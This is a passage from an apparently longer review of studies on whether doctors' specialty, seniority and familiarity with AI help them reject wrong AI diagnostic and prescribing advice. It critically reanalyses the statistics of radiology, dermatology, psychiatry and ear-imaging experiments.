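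Finally, doctors consult each other more in some specialties than in others. In the mock ward, junior intensive care doctors wanted a second opinion in 70% of trials. Doctors in specialties with this habit may stop more bad advice even if they are individually no better at recognising it.

### Radiologists and other physicians reading the same X-rays

To separate specialty from most of these differences, researchers can give doctors from several specialties the same cases and the same advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all in the US or Canada. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong, and the researchers randomly varied which cases came with the wrong ones. The wrong diagnoses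 came with plausible but false supporting findings.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong advice rejected, all decisions | 50% | 38% |
| Right advice rejected, all decisions | about 10% | about 25% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | about 1.3 | about 0.4 |

The first two rows come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its figures. Radiologists rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, so they were better at telling the two apart. If they had only been more suspicious of advice in general, they would have rejected more of both. The bias *c* was positive and similar in the two groups (about 0.65 for radiologists and 0.5 for the others), so both tended to accept the advice.

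If a hospital made the internal and emergency physicians suspicious enough to reject half of the wrong advice, as the radiologists did, they would also reject about 35% of the right advice. Training in reading X-rays would address the gap between them and the radiologists more directly than a warning about AI.

The two groups differed by about 13 percentage points in how often they rejected wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because they had planned to analyse the groups separately. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Experience may explain part of the gap, since the radiologists had practised for 7.2 years on average and the others for about 4.6.

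Gaube and colleagues also classify individual physicians, calling those who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, so these labels may largely reflect chance. If every radiologist had tossed a coin for each piece of wrong advice, about 25% would have accepted both and 25% would have rejected both, close to the observed 27.5% and 28.3%. The same calculation for the other physicians, using their average rejection rate, predicts 39% and 14%, compared with the observed 41.7% and 17.3%. Chance could also explain why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible. Some physicians probably are more easily misled than others, but identifying them would require many more wrong diagnoses per physician.

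All of the advice came from human experts, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians showed no clear difference. The label had no significant effect on either group's final diagnoses, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not protect them from incorrect advice.

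No physician in the experiment read the X-rays without advice, so some of the internal and emergency physicians' errors may be ones they would have made alone. The scoring also counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician's alternative was wrong too. The scores therefore measure detection fairly directly but overstate how many patients would have received the right diagnosis.

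### Whether annotations help non-radiologists more

Annotations showing where to look on an X-ray might help non-radiologists most if they are worse at checking the image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this with radiologists and with internal and emergency physicians. They analyzed 222 physicians' reviews of six X-rays, each shown with or without an annotation marking where the suggested condition was visible. Annotations raised the internal and emergency physicians' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.41 points (p = 0.120).

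The results don't establish that non-experts benefited more from annotation than radiologists did, although the title and abstract emphasise the benefit to non-experts. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when its size hardly differs between them. Researchers would usually test for a difference by including an interaction between annotation and specialty in their statistical model. The reported model doesn't include this interaction, though it does include one between annotation and the supposed source of the advice.

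The 2.25-point difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The published p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 points for the internal and emergency physicians and 2.2 for the radiologists, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.6 points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 2.25 points would take roughly 20 times as many physicians. The radiologists also had less room to improve, because they were already more accurate.

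A more serious limitation of the 2023 experiment is that all of the advice was correct. Physicians who agreed with everything would have scored perfectly, so an annotation that made them less critical would have seemed helpful. When the advice is wrong, the same annotation might lead a non-radiologist to mistake a normal shadow for pneumonia. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians who saw boxes seldom reached the right diagnosis when the advice was wrong. The 2023 experiment is therefore evidence that annotations help non-radiologists accept good advice, but it didn't test whether they help anyone reject bad advice.

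Its findings on trust also differ from those of the 2021 experiment. Radiologists were more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, while the other physicians' confidence hardly changed. According to the abstract, physicians also rated AI advice as higher in quality than human advice, but the difference in the paper's own analysis was only 0.03 points (p = 0.77).

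### General practitioners and skin lesions

Most studies test a single specialty. Micocci and colleagues showed 50 GPs, three quarters of whom had less than five years of experience, pictures of ten skin lesions. The GPs gave a diagnosis and a plan for each lesion, saw a fictitious AI's diagnosis, and could then change their answers. The AI was right about eight lesions but labelled one harmless lesion malignant and one malignant lesion harmless.

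For the two lesions with wrong advice, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%, and correct plans from 54% to 25%. The GPs made 100 diagnoses on these lesions, so they abandoned at least 24 of their 46 correct ones. A GP who followed the AI's advice would have sent the patient with the harmless lesion for an urgent appointment and might have sent the patient with cancer home.

Nagendran and colleagues cite this study for the finding that only 10% of 50 GPs correctly disagreed with wrong advice. That 10% were the five GPs who scored above zero on an index based on signal detection theory. Since GPs correctly diagnosed nearly half of these lesions on their own, the difficulty of the lesions explains only part of the failure to reject wrong advice.

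GPs who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, were better at rejecting the wrong diagnoses (p = 0.005). This fits the idea that training in the task matters more than specialty, because all participants were GPs. But this compares five GPs with the other 45, and only 4% of the sample used a dermatoscope every week. Those who used one may also have already been more interested in skin disease. The GPs who resisted the wrong advice were also more confident in dermatology overall (p = 0.049 for diagnoses and p = 0.024 for plans). The remaining characteristics, including training, showed only moderate tendencies.

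### Psychiatrists and antidepressants

The psychiatrists in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) seem to have ignored much of the advice, whether it was good or bad. The participants were 220 US clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, 89% of them psychiatrists. Each chose a drug for 17 written cases: five without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one. One bad recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient whose high blood pressure had already caused heart disease.

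Five experts in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Clinicians averaged 0.357 without recommendations, 0.384 with good ones and 0.299 with bad ones. Always following the recommendations would have averaged 1 with good ones and 0 with bad ones. Only the fall with bad recommendations was statistically significant, so good recommendations had no clear benefit to offset this harm.

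These scores are not error rates. An average of 0.30 could mean that clinicians made a best choice for 30% of patients and a worst choice for 70%, or a fair choice for 60% and a worst choice for 40%. Patients would probably be safer in the second case. The low score without advice suggests that practising clinicians often disagree with the experts, which is unsurprising when nobody can be sure in advance which drug will work.

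Some recommendations came with an explanation, such as four details from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI. Clinicians who saw bad recommendations with this explanation had the lowest average score (0.262), significantly below the score without advice. Those who saw bad recommendations with no explanation averaged 0.298, which was not significantly different from 0.262. The evidence that the explanation failed to protect clinicians from bad advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered their scores further.

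Clinicians within this group also used the AI very differently. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. An experiment that happened to recruit more psychiatrists from one end of this range could give a different impression of how psychiatrists respond to AI advice.

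### Why the rates do not rank specialties

The 2026 study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how much the results depend on which decisions researchers count. Ear specialists and trainees made 1,300 diagnoses from images, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases, then accepted its answer in 395 of them. Only 16 of the accepted answers were wrong. In another 33 cases, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis and were right. The AI was therefore wrong in at least 49 of the disagreements, and clinicians followed it in at most a third of those.

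In the same study, 46 correct diagnoses became incorrect after clinicians saw the AI's answer. At most 13 of these changes can be over-reliance on the AI. In the other 33, the clinician and the AI had initially agreed on the right diagnosis, so the clinician who then abandoned it wasn't following wrong advice.

Putting the results for wrong advice from several studies side by side gives something that looks like a league table:

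| Doctors | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care doctors | Unsafe doses not stopped | 17% |
| Ear specialists and trainees | Wrong diagnoses accepted after first disagreeing | At most 33% |
| Radiologists | Wrong X-ray diagnoses accepted | 50% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | Wrong X-ray diagnoses accepted | 62% |
| General practitioners | Incorrect skin diagnoses after wrong advice | 78% |

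Only the radiologists and the internal and emergency physicians can be compared fairly, because they judged the same X-rays with the same advice. The intensive care doctors look best partly because the unsafe doses they were shown were so extreme. The ear specialists' figure excludes cases where they made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, while the GPs' figure includes such cases. The GPs had misdiagnosed 54% of the lesions before seeing any advice, so the AI accounts for 24 of the 78 percentage points in their figure. The antidepressant study can't be included in the table because it reports scores instead of a rate.

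A specialty's result also depends on which cases the researchers choose. GPs in the skin study correctly diagnosed 73.6% of everyday lesions without help, but only 37.5% of lesions the researchers had chosen as hard to interpret. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, both groups did fairly well on one X-ray whether the advice was right or wrong. Wrong advice made a large difference on X-rays with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it. Radiologists would look much easier to mislead in an experiment that used only X-rays of that kind.

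Even if researchers solved these problems, the studies would still differ in how they recruited doctors, how often the AI was wrong and whether doctors had to commit to an answer first. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of AI in remote consultations, had a similar problem and concluded that its studies should not be treated as estimates of one common effect.

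Studies would be easier to compare if they also measured how often doctors make the same errors without advice. The design of *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes such a baseline. In consultations without AI help, the software still produces a suggestion but doesn't show it to the doctor. When that suggestion is wrong, the researchers can compare how often doctors make the same mistake with and without the suggestion on the screen.

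A good test of specialty would combine such a baseline with a task that several specialties share. Choosing antidepressants would be suitable because both psychiatrists and GPs prescribe them, but only 18 of the 220 clinicians in the study by Jacobs and colleagues worked in primary care. GPs and dermatologists could also judge the same pictures of skin lesions.

### Advice from outside one's own field

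Doctors often seek advice because a problem is outside their specialty, where they are least able to check the advice they get. An internist who asks a kidney specialist about a rare disease can judge whether the reply fits the patient's history, but she may not know whether the suggested treatment is sound. She has the same difficulty if an AI answers instead.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They followed the advice at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from AI or a human. This fits the 2021 X-ray experiment, where internal and emergency physicians rated advice about equally whether it was labelled as AI or human.

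Equal adoption rates show that an AI label makes these physicians neither more nor less likely to follow a recommendation. They don't measure how well the physicians catch errors, because physicians who accepted every recommendation from both sources would also have equal rates.

Clinicians judging advice in their own field may care more about who wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing its source. They couldn't tell AI-written advice from expert advice, but 93.55% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This is weaker evidence of a bias against AI than it seems, because the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, and a participant who liked an answer may have concluded that an expert wrote it.

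The radiologists in the 2021 experiment provide better evidence that specialists can be harsher judges of AI in their own field, because the researchers randomly labeled the advice as coming from AI or a colleague. But the radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses labeled as AI advice about as readily as those labeled as a colleague's. Their ability to read the X-ray distinguished them from the other physicians.

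A hospital can have someone else check the AI's advice when the doctor receiving it is unable to catch errors. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes an English hospital trust that began using AI in November 2024 to assess suspected skin cancers referred by GPs. Over three months, the AI assessed 1,230 lesions. An independent dermatologist reviewed 519 of the assessments before the patient was discharged or sent to an in-person appointment, and patients with the other 711 lesions saw a dermatologist in person. Doctors trained to diagnose skin cancer therefore checked the AI's work, so it mattered much less whether GPs could spot its mistakes.

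## Whether experience protects clinicians from wrong advice

A hospital with too few specialists to check an AI's advice might give the job to its most senior doctors instead. The result would depend on what seniority brings, and researchers use "experience" to mean at least four different things, some of which a doctor can have without the others.

### Years, grade, skill and familiarity with AI

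| Kind of experience | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Years in practice | The doctor has seen more patients, including unusual ones | Knowledge she seldom uses fades, and habits become hard to change |
| Grade | She has less to fear from overruling the AI | She may dismiss good advice, and juniors may not question her |
| Skill without AI | She often knows the right answer before the AI gives a wrong one | She has more right answers to abandon |
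| Familiarity with AI | She knows the mistakes a system tends to make | After a long run of right answers, she may stop checking |

A doctor's skill without AI is a closer measure of task expertise than years of practice or grade, but researchers can measure it only by having doctors judge extra cases alone. Many more studies report years and grade because researchers can collect each with one question on a form. Both are rough substitutes for task expertise, since a doctor with 20 years in practice may have read fewer mammograms than a resident who reads them every day.

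In the mock ward, junior and senior intensive care doctors stopped similar shares of the unsafe doses. Festor and colleagues also checked whether doctors accepted more unsafe advice if their first dose was far from the group's average, which may be a sign of weaker judgement. They found no significant correlation, although the doctors who missed the most unsafe doses tended to start further from the average. The doctors let through only about 13 unsafe doses, too few to rule out a link.

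### Radiologists with more years of reading

Years of reading scans did help in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks, after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives their accuracy by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
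|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists graded five or six correctly on average, and inexperienced ones two or three. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the inexperienced. The very experienced seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They weren't just more suspicious of AI, because they rejected slightly fewer right suggestions than the inexperienced did (about 18%, compared with 20%). These rates follow from the middle column, because a radiologist who rejected a right suggestion always graded the mammogram wrongly.

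These figures compare radiologists' accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones, so they don't show how each group would have done alone. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 50% of those 12 mammograms correctly without help, and very experienced ones 75%, then the wrong suggestions lowered each group's accuracy by about 30 percentage points. In that case, the very experienced radiologists made fewer mistakes because they knew more about mammograms, not because they were harder to mislead.

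Either way, they got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites a mammography study, apparently this one, as one reason to question whether human readers will catch an AI's errors.

A small study of brain scans did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable:

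| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups performed almost equally without AI, so a difference in unaided skill can't explain why the inexperienced readers changed their ratings most. This is better evidence that experience itself makes readers harder to mislead. But each row probably comes from only three people, and one stubborn or suggestible reader could change its figures a lot. The table also covers only false alarms. A very experienced reader who ignores a mark on a normal artery might still search less carefully when the AI marks nothing, and so miss a real aneurysm.

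### Professors, residents and the confidence to refuse

In the 2026 study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors were more willing than residents to reject the AI's answer. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors rejected the AI's answer 34% of the time, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents.

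Professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's answer (42%), about the same rate as senior residents (14 of 30, or 47%). The study's totals imply that junior residents were right in only 8 of 48 (17%), so they were quite willing to reject the AI's answer but seldom had a better one. It is harder to tell whether professors caught a larger share of the AI's mistakes than senior residents did, because that also depends on how many of the 16 uncaught mistakes each group accepted.

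Seniority may matter more once a doctor has noticed that something is wrong. The radiology residents studied by Atman and colleagues sometimes graded a breast case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They paired a wrong grade with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Some of these residents apparently knew enough to object but gave way on the decision that affects the patient, like the two junior doctors whom the nurse talked into accepting an unsafe dose. More senior radiologists might have held firm, but the study included none.

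### Why experience may not predict who benefits

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, seem to contradict the mammography result. They analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of each of 15 findings from 0 to 100, with AI on some cases and without it on others. For each radiologist, they calculated:

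benefit = average error without AI − average error with AI

AI reduced some radiologists' average error, meaning the distance between their estimate and a reference probability, by up to 1.4 points and increased that of others by up to 1.3. The error fell by an average of 0.47 points among the half who benefited more and rose by 0.36 among the other half.

Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict whether a radiologist would be in the half that benefited more from AI. When Yu and colleagues combined all three to predict benefit, the radiologists expected to benefit less improved by 0.09 points and those expected to benefit more improved by 0.07. Both estimates are imprecise, so experience could still account for part of the gap between radiologists. The AI's accuracy was a better guide to whether it helped, since inaccurate predictions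 made radiologists' estimates worse overall.

Yu and colleagues' result is compatible with the mammography experiment because they measured the average benefit across right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and junior readers gain 15 percentage points of accuracy when it is right and lose 40 when it is wrong. Their average gain is 4 points (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40). If senior readers gain 10 points and lose 20, their average gain is also 4. By this measure, experience would appear irrelevant, although wrong advice lowers the juniors' accuracy by twice as much.

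Many researchers have expected weaker readers to benefit most. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) found that a computer aid for mammograms helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. This is plausible, because a strong reader has more right answers to lose and less to learn from the aid. But Yu and colleagues show that chance can easily produce the same pattern. Suppose two radiologists have the same true average error of 10, but in the test without AI, one scores 12 and the other 8 by chance. If both then use a useless AI, each will score about 10. The AI will seem to have helped the seemingly weaker radiologist by 2 points and harmed the seemingly stronger one by 2.

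To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided error on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, radiologists appeared to gain about 0.3 points more from AI for each extra point of unaided error. With separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* avoids this problem by grouping readers by years of experience. Several of its studies suggest that less experienced readers gain more from AI. In one study of 18 readers, AI helped those with under five years' experience find about the same share of lung nodules as those with ten or more. However, many of the studies had only one reader in an experience group. Even if less experienced readers do gain more, that wouldn't show which readers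 are best at catching bad advice.

### The claim that physicians are resilient

The strongest recent claim that expertise protects clinicians comes from a study of skin disease that Nature Medicine published on 4 August 2026 (Columbia DBMI). According to the abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, language model explanations made lay people follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while "experienced" primary care physicians "remained resilient". Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

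The study's preprint, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the details. It has the same numbers of lay people and physicians as the published abstract:

- 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two.
- 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin diseases, without any patient history. The AI was right about 9.5 of the 12 on average.
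- 320 medical students did the physicians' task.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats. Some participants saw the AI's diagnosis with only its confidence, and others also saw a heat map, similar images that shared the AI's diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a separate language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the first AI's diagnosis and told it to explain the reasons, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

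They also randomly assigned participants either to make their own diagnosis and then see the AI's, or to see the AI's diagnosis from the start and then reconsider with it hidden.

For lay people, the written explanations had the largest effect in both directions:

| Format | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
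| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Lay people's accuracy depended significantly more on whether the AI was right when it gave a written explanation than when it gave only a diagnosis (p = 0.032). Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points with written explanations and by 14.6 points with the diagnosis only, but this difference could have been chance (p = 0.11). By these figures, written explanations would improve lay accuracy more than the diagnosis only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. Even then, written explanations could still be more dangerous if the extra mistakes included missed melanomas.

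Physicians' results were very different. Their first-listed diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 33.0% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points in any format. Written explanations raised their accuracy least (by 17.7 points) and a diagnosis alone raised it most (by 25.8), but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Zewe's statement that clinicians "performed best" without an explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

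### Too little room to fall

The comparison with lay people can't show that physicians are more resilient to wrong advice, because the physicians' baseline accuracy was 11.5%. Even if every physician had followed every piece of wrong advice, their accuracy would have dropped by at most 11.5 points, less than the 14.6 points that lay people lost in their best format.

The experiment also had very few correct initial diagnoses that wrong advice could change. About 76 physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and each then saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or 190 in total. If they initially diagnosed 11.5% of those photographs correctly, wrong advice could have changed only about 22 correct diagnoses, or five or six per explanation format.

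In the other 168 or so cases, the physician started with a wrong diagnosis. If she then switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis, her accuracy stayed at zero. The switch could still matter to the patient, who might get a harmful treatment instead of a useless one. To find out how often this happened, researchers would have to count how many of the physicians' wrong final answers matched the AI's.

According to Zewe, Xu's explanation is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, "so a bad explanation gets caught". But in this experiment the diagnoses they had in mind were wrong nearly nine times in ten, which made them a poor standard for checking the AI.

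Other results from the experiment suggest some caution among physicians. With AI, they included the right diagnosis among their three answers 59.6% of the time but ranked it first only 33.0% of the time. Without AI, the figures were 16.1% and 11.5%. Many physicians seem to have kept their own first choice and added the AI's diagnosis below it. This habit would protect a right first answer from wrong advice but would also leave many wrong first answers in place when the advice was right.

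Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). Xu and colleagues report that this benefit held when the AI was wrong. A doctor who has made a wrong diagnosis but is unsure of it can still ask a colleague.

Wrong advice has done more harm where physicians' accuracy had more room to fall. The general practitioners studied by Micocci and colleagues made about half as many correct diagnoses after seeing wrong advice on skin lesions, yet their confidence rose by 5.7 points. Most had less than five years of experience, so more experienced doctors might have resisted better, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that physicians are resilient to wrong advice.

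### Who counts as deferential

Xu and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing physicians with medical students on the same difficult task. They call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for other characteristics, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

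The "deferential" label doesn't show that a physician deferred, however. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two photographs wrong (0.885²). Some physicians saw three or four wrong predictions, so on average about 74% of physicians who ignored the AI would still be labeled deferential. For lay people, who were right 69.7% of the time without AI and saw two wrong predictions, the figure would be 9% (0.303²).

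A difference in skill could therefore explain the whole gap between students and physicians. If students were right 8% of the time without AI, about 81% of those who ignored it would still count as deferential, seven points more than among physicians. Xu and colleagues also report that students relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. This would be better evidence that students defer more if their accuracy fell further than physicians' from an equally low start, but the reported statistical test compares the deferential share, not the fall in accuracy.

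The same problem affects another of Xu and colleagues' findings, that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people). They conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This may be true, but weak diagnosticians would be more likely to be labelled deferential even if nobody had followed the AI.

In the combined sample of students and physicians, the deferential share did not rise or fall steadily with years in practice. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the share was 4 percentage points lower for those with 5 to 10 years, 16 points lower for those with 10 to 20 years, and 3 points lower for those with more than 20. Only the 16-point difference was statistically significant, and the estimate for the most experienced group was very imprecise. Participants who did better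 on three short reasoning puzzles were less likely to be deferential (p < 0.001), but they may also have been better diagnosticians.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

The experiment tests the effect of order more fairly, because random assignment should put equally skilled physicians in both groups. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. This could be a serious problem for systems that show their reasoning before the doctor has formed a view.

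But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. After adjustment for other characteristics, the difference shrank to 12.1 points and could have been chance (p = 0.15). With the bare diagnosis, order made almost no difference. Order also had no clear effect on final accuracy, which differed between the two orders by 2 points among physicians (p = 0.57) and by half a point among lay people (p = 0.65).

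The preprint's abstract states that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong. The published abstract states only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay too close to the first answer seen. The results support the weaker wording. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion, as the researchers recommend, is still sensible when there is time.

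### Familiarity with AI

Doctors who have used AI for years might learn where it fails, or they might only come to like or dislike it. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew machine learning well followed far fewer recommendations than those who didn't, but that alone doesn't show that they spotted the bad ones. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, recorded radiologists' past use of computer aids because a senior radiologist had warned that bad experiences with older systems could make many colleagues distrust a new one.

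Training doesn't guarantee protection either, since the physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of it and still did worse when some recommendations contained errors. Familiarity probably improves detection only if doctors find out when the AI was wrong.

### Whether feedback teaches detection

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians can learn from their patients' outcomes that an AI's advice is wrong. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments. The physicians averaged 13.1 years of experience in one experiment and 10.6 in the other. Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

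The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that works: "high" label | Drug that works: "low" label | Useless drug: "high" label | Useless drug: "low" label |
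|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels, and seeing 60 outcomes did not stop them. When the drug worked, the average physician treated about ten fewer patients with the "low" label than with the "high" label. Treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so this gap meant about five fewer recoveries per physician.

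The ratings hardly changed between the two experiments, although the drug worked in one and did nothing in the other. Ratings for patients with the "high" label were close to 70 in both, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have judged the drug mostly by how treated patients did, without comparing them with untreated patients. They treated fewer patients when the drug did nothing, so the evidence may have affected some physicians' decisions more than their ratings.

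Following the labels also hid the evidence that they were wrong. Because physicians gave the working drug to more patients with the "high" label, more of those patients recovered, about 19 of 30 compared with 14 of 30 among the others. A physician who noticed only this would think the AI had been right. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare recovery between the labels separately for treated and untreated patients.

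The experiments provide little evidence on whether years in practice protect physicians from wrong advice, because Vinas and colleagues did not compare physicians by experience. The disease was also invented, so experienced physicians could not draw on the medical knowledge that would normally help them doubt a label. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an official classification can be reasonable when a physician knows nothing else about the disease. They also didn't tell physicians whether anyone had validated the AI. No group saw the patients without labels, or with labels from a human expert, so the results don't show that physicians trust an AI more than another source. In the researchers' earlier study, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that did not come from an AI.

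Clinicians might learn more from experience when the feedback is clearer. If a biopsy shows that the AI mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, the doctor learns that this advice was wrong. Years of practice with an AI that recommends drugs would mostly provide weaker evidence of whether its advice was right, as with antidepressants.

Even a doctor who made the right comparisons would need many patients to tell whether the label was useful. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 patients labelled "high" and 17 labelled "low". With so few patients, the two groups' recovery rates could easily differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance, so the doctor couldn't distinguish a useless label from a moderately useful one. A hospital that pooled the records of 100 such doctors could reduce this margin to about 3 points, provided that they had treated enough patients against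 the AI's advice to allow a comparison.
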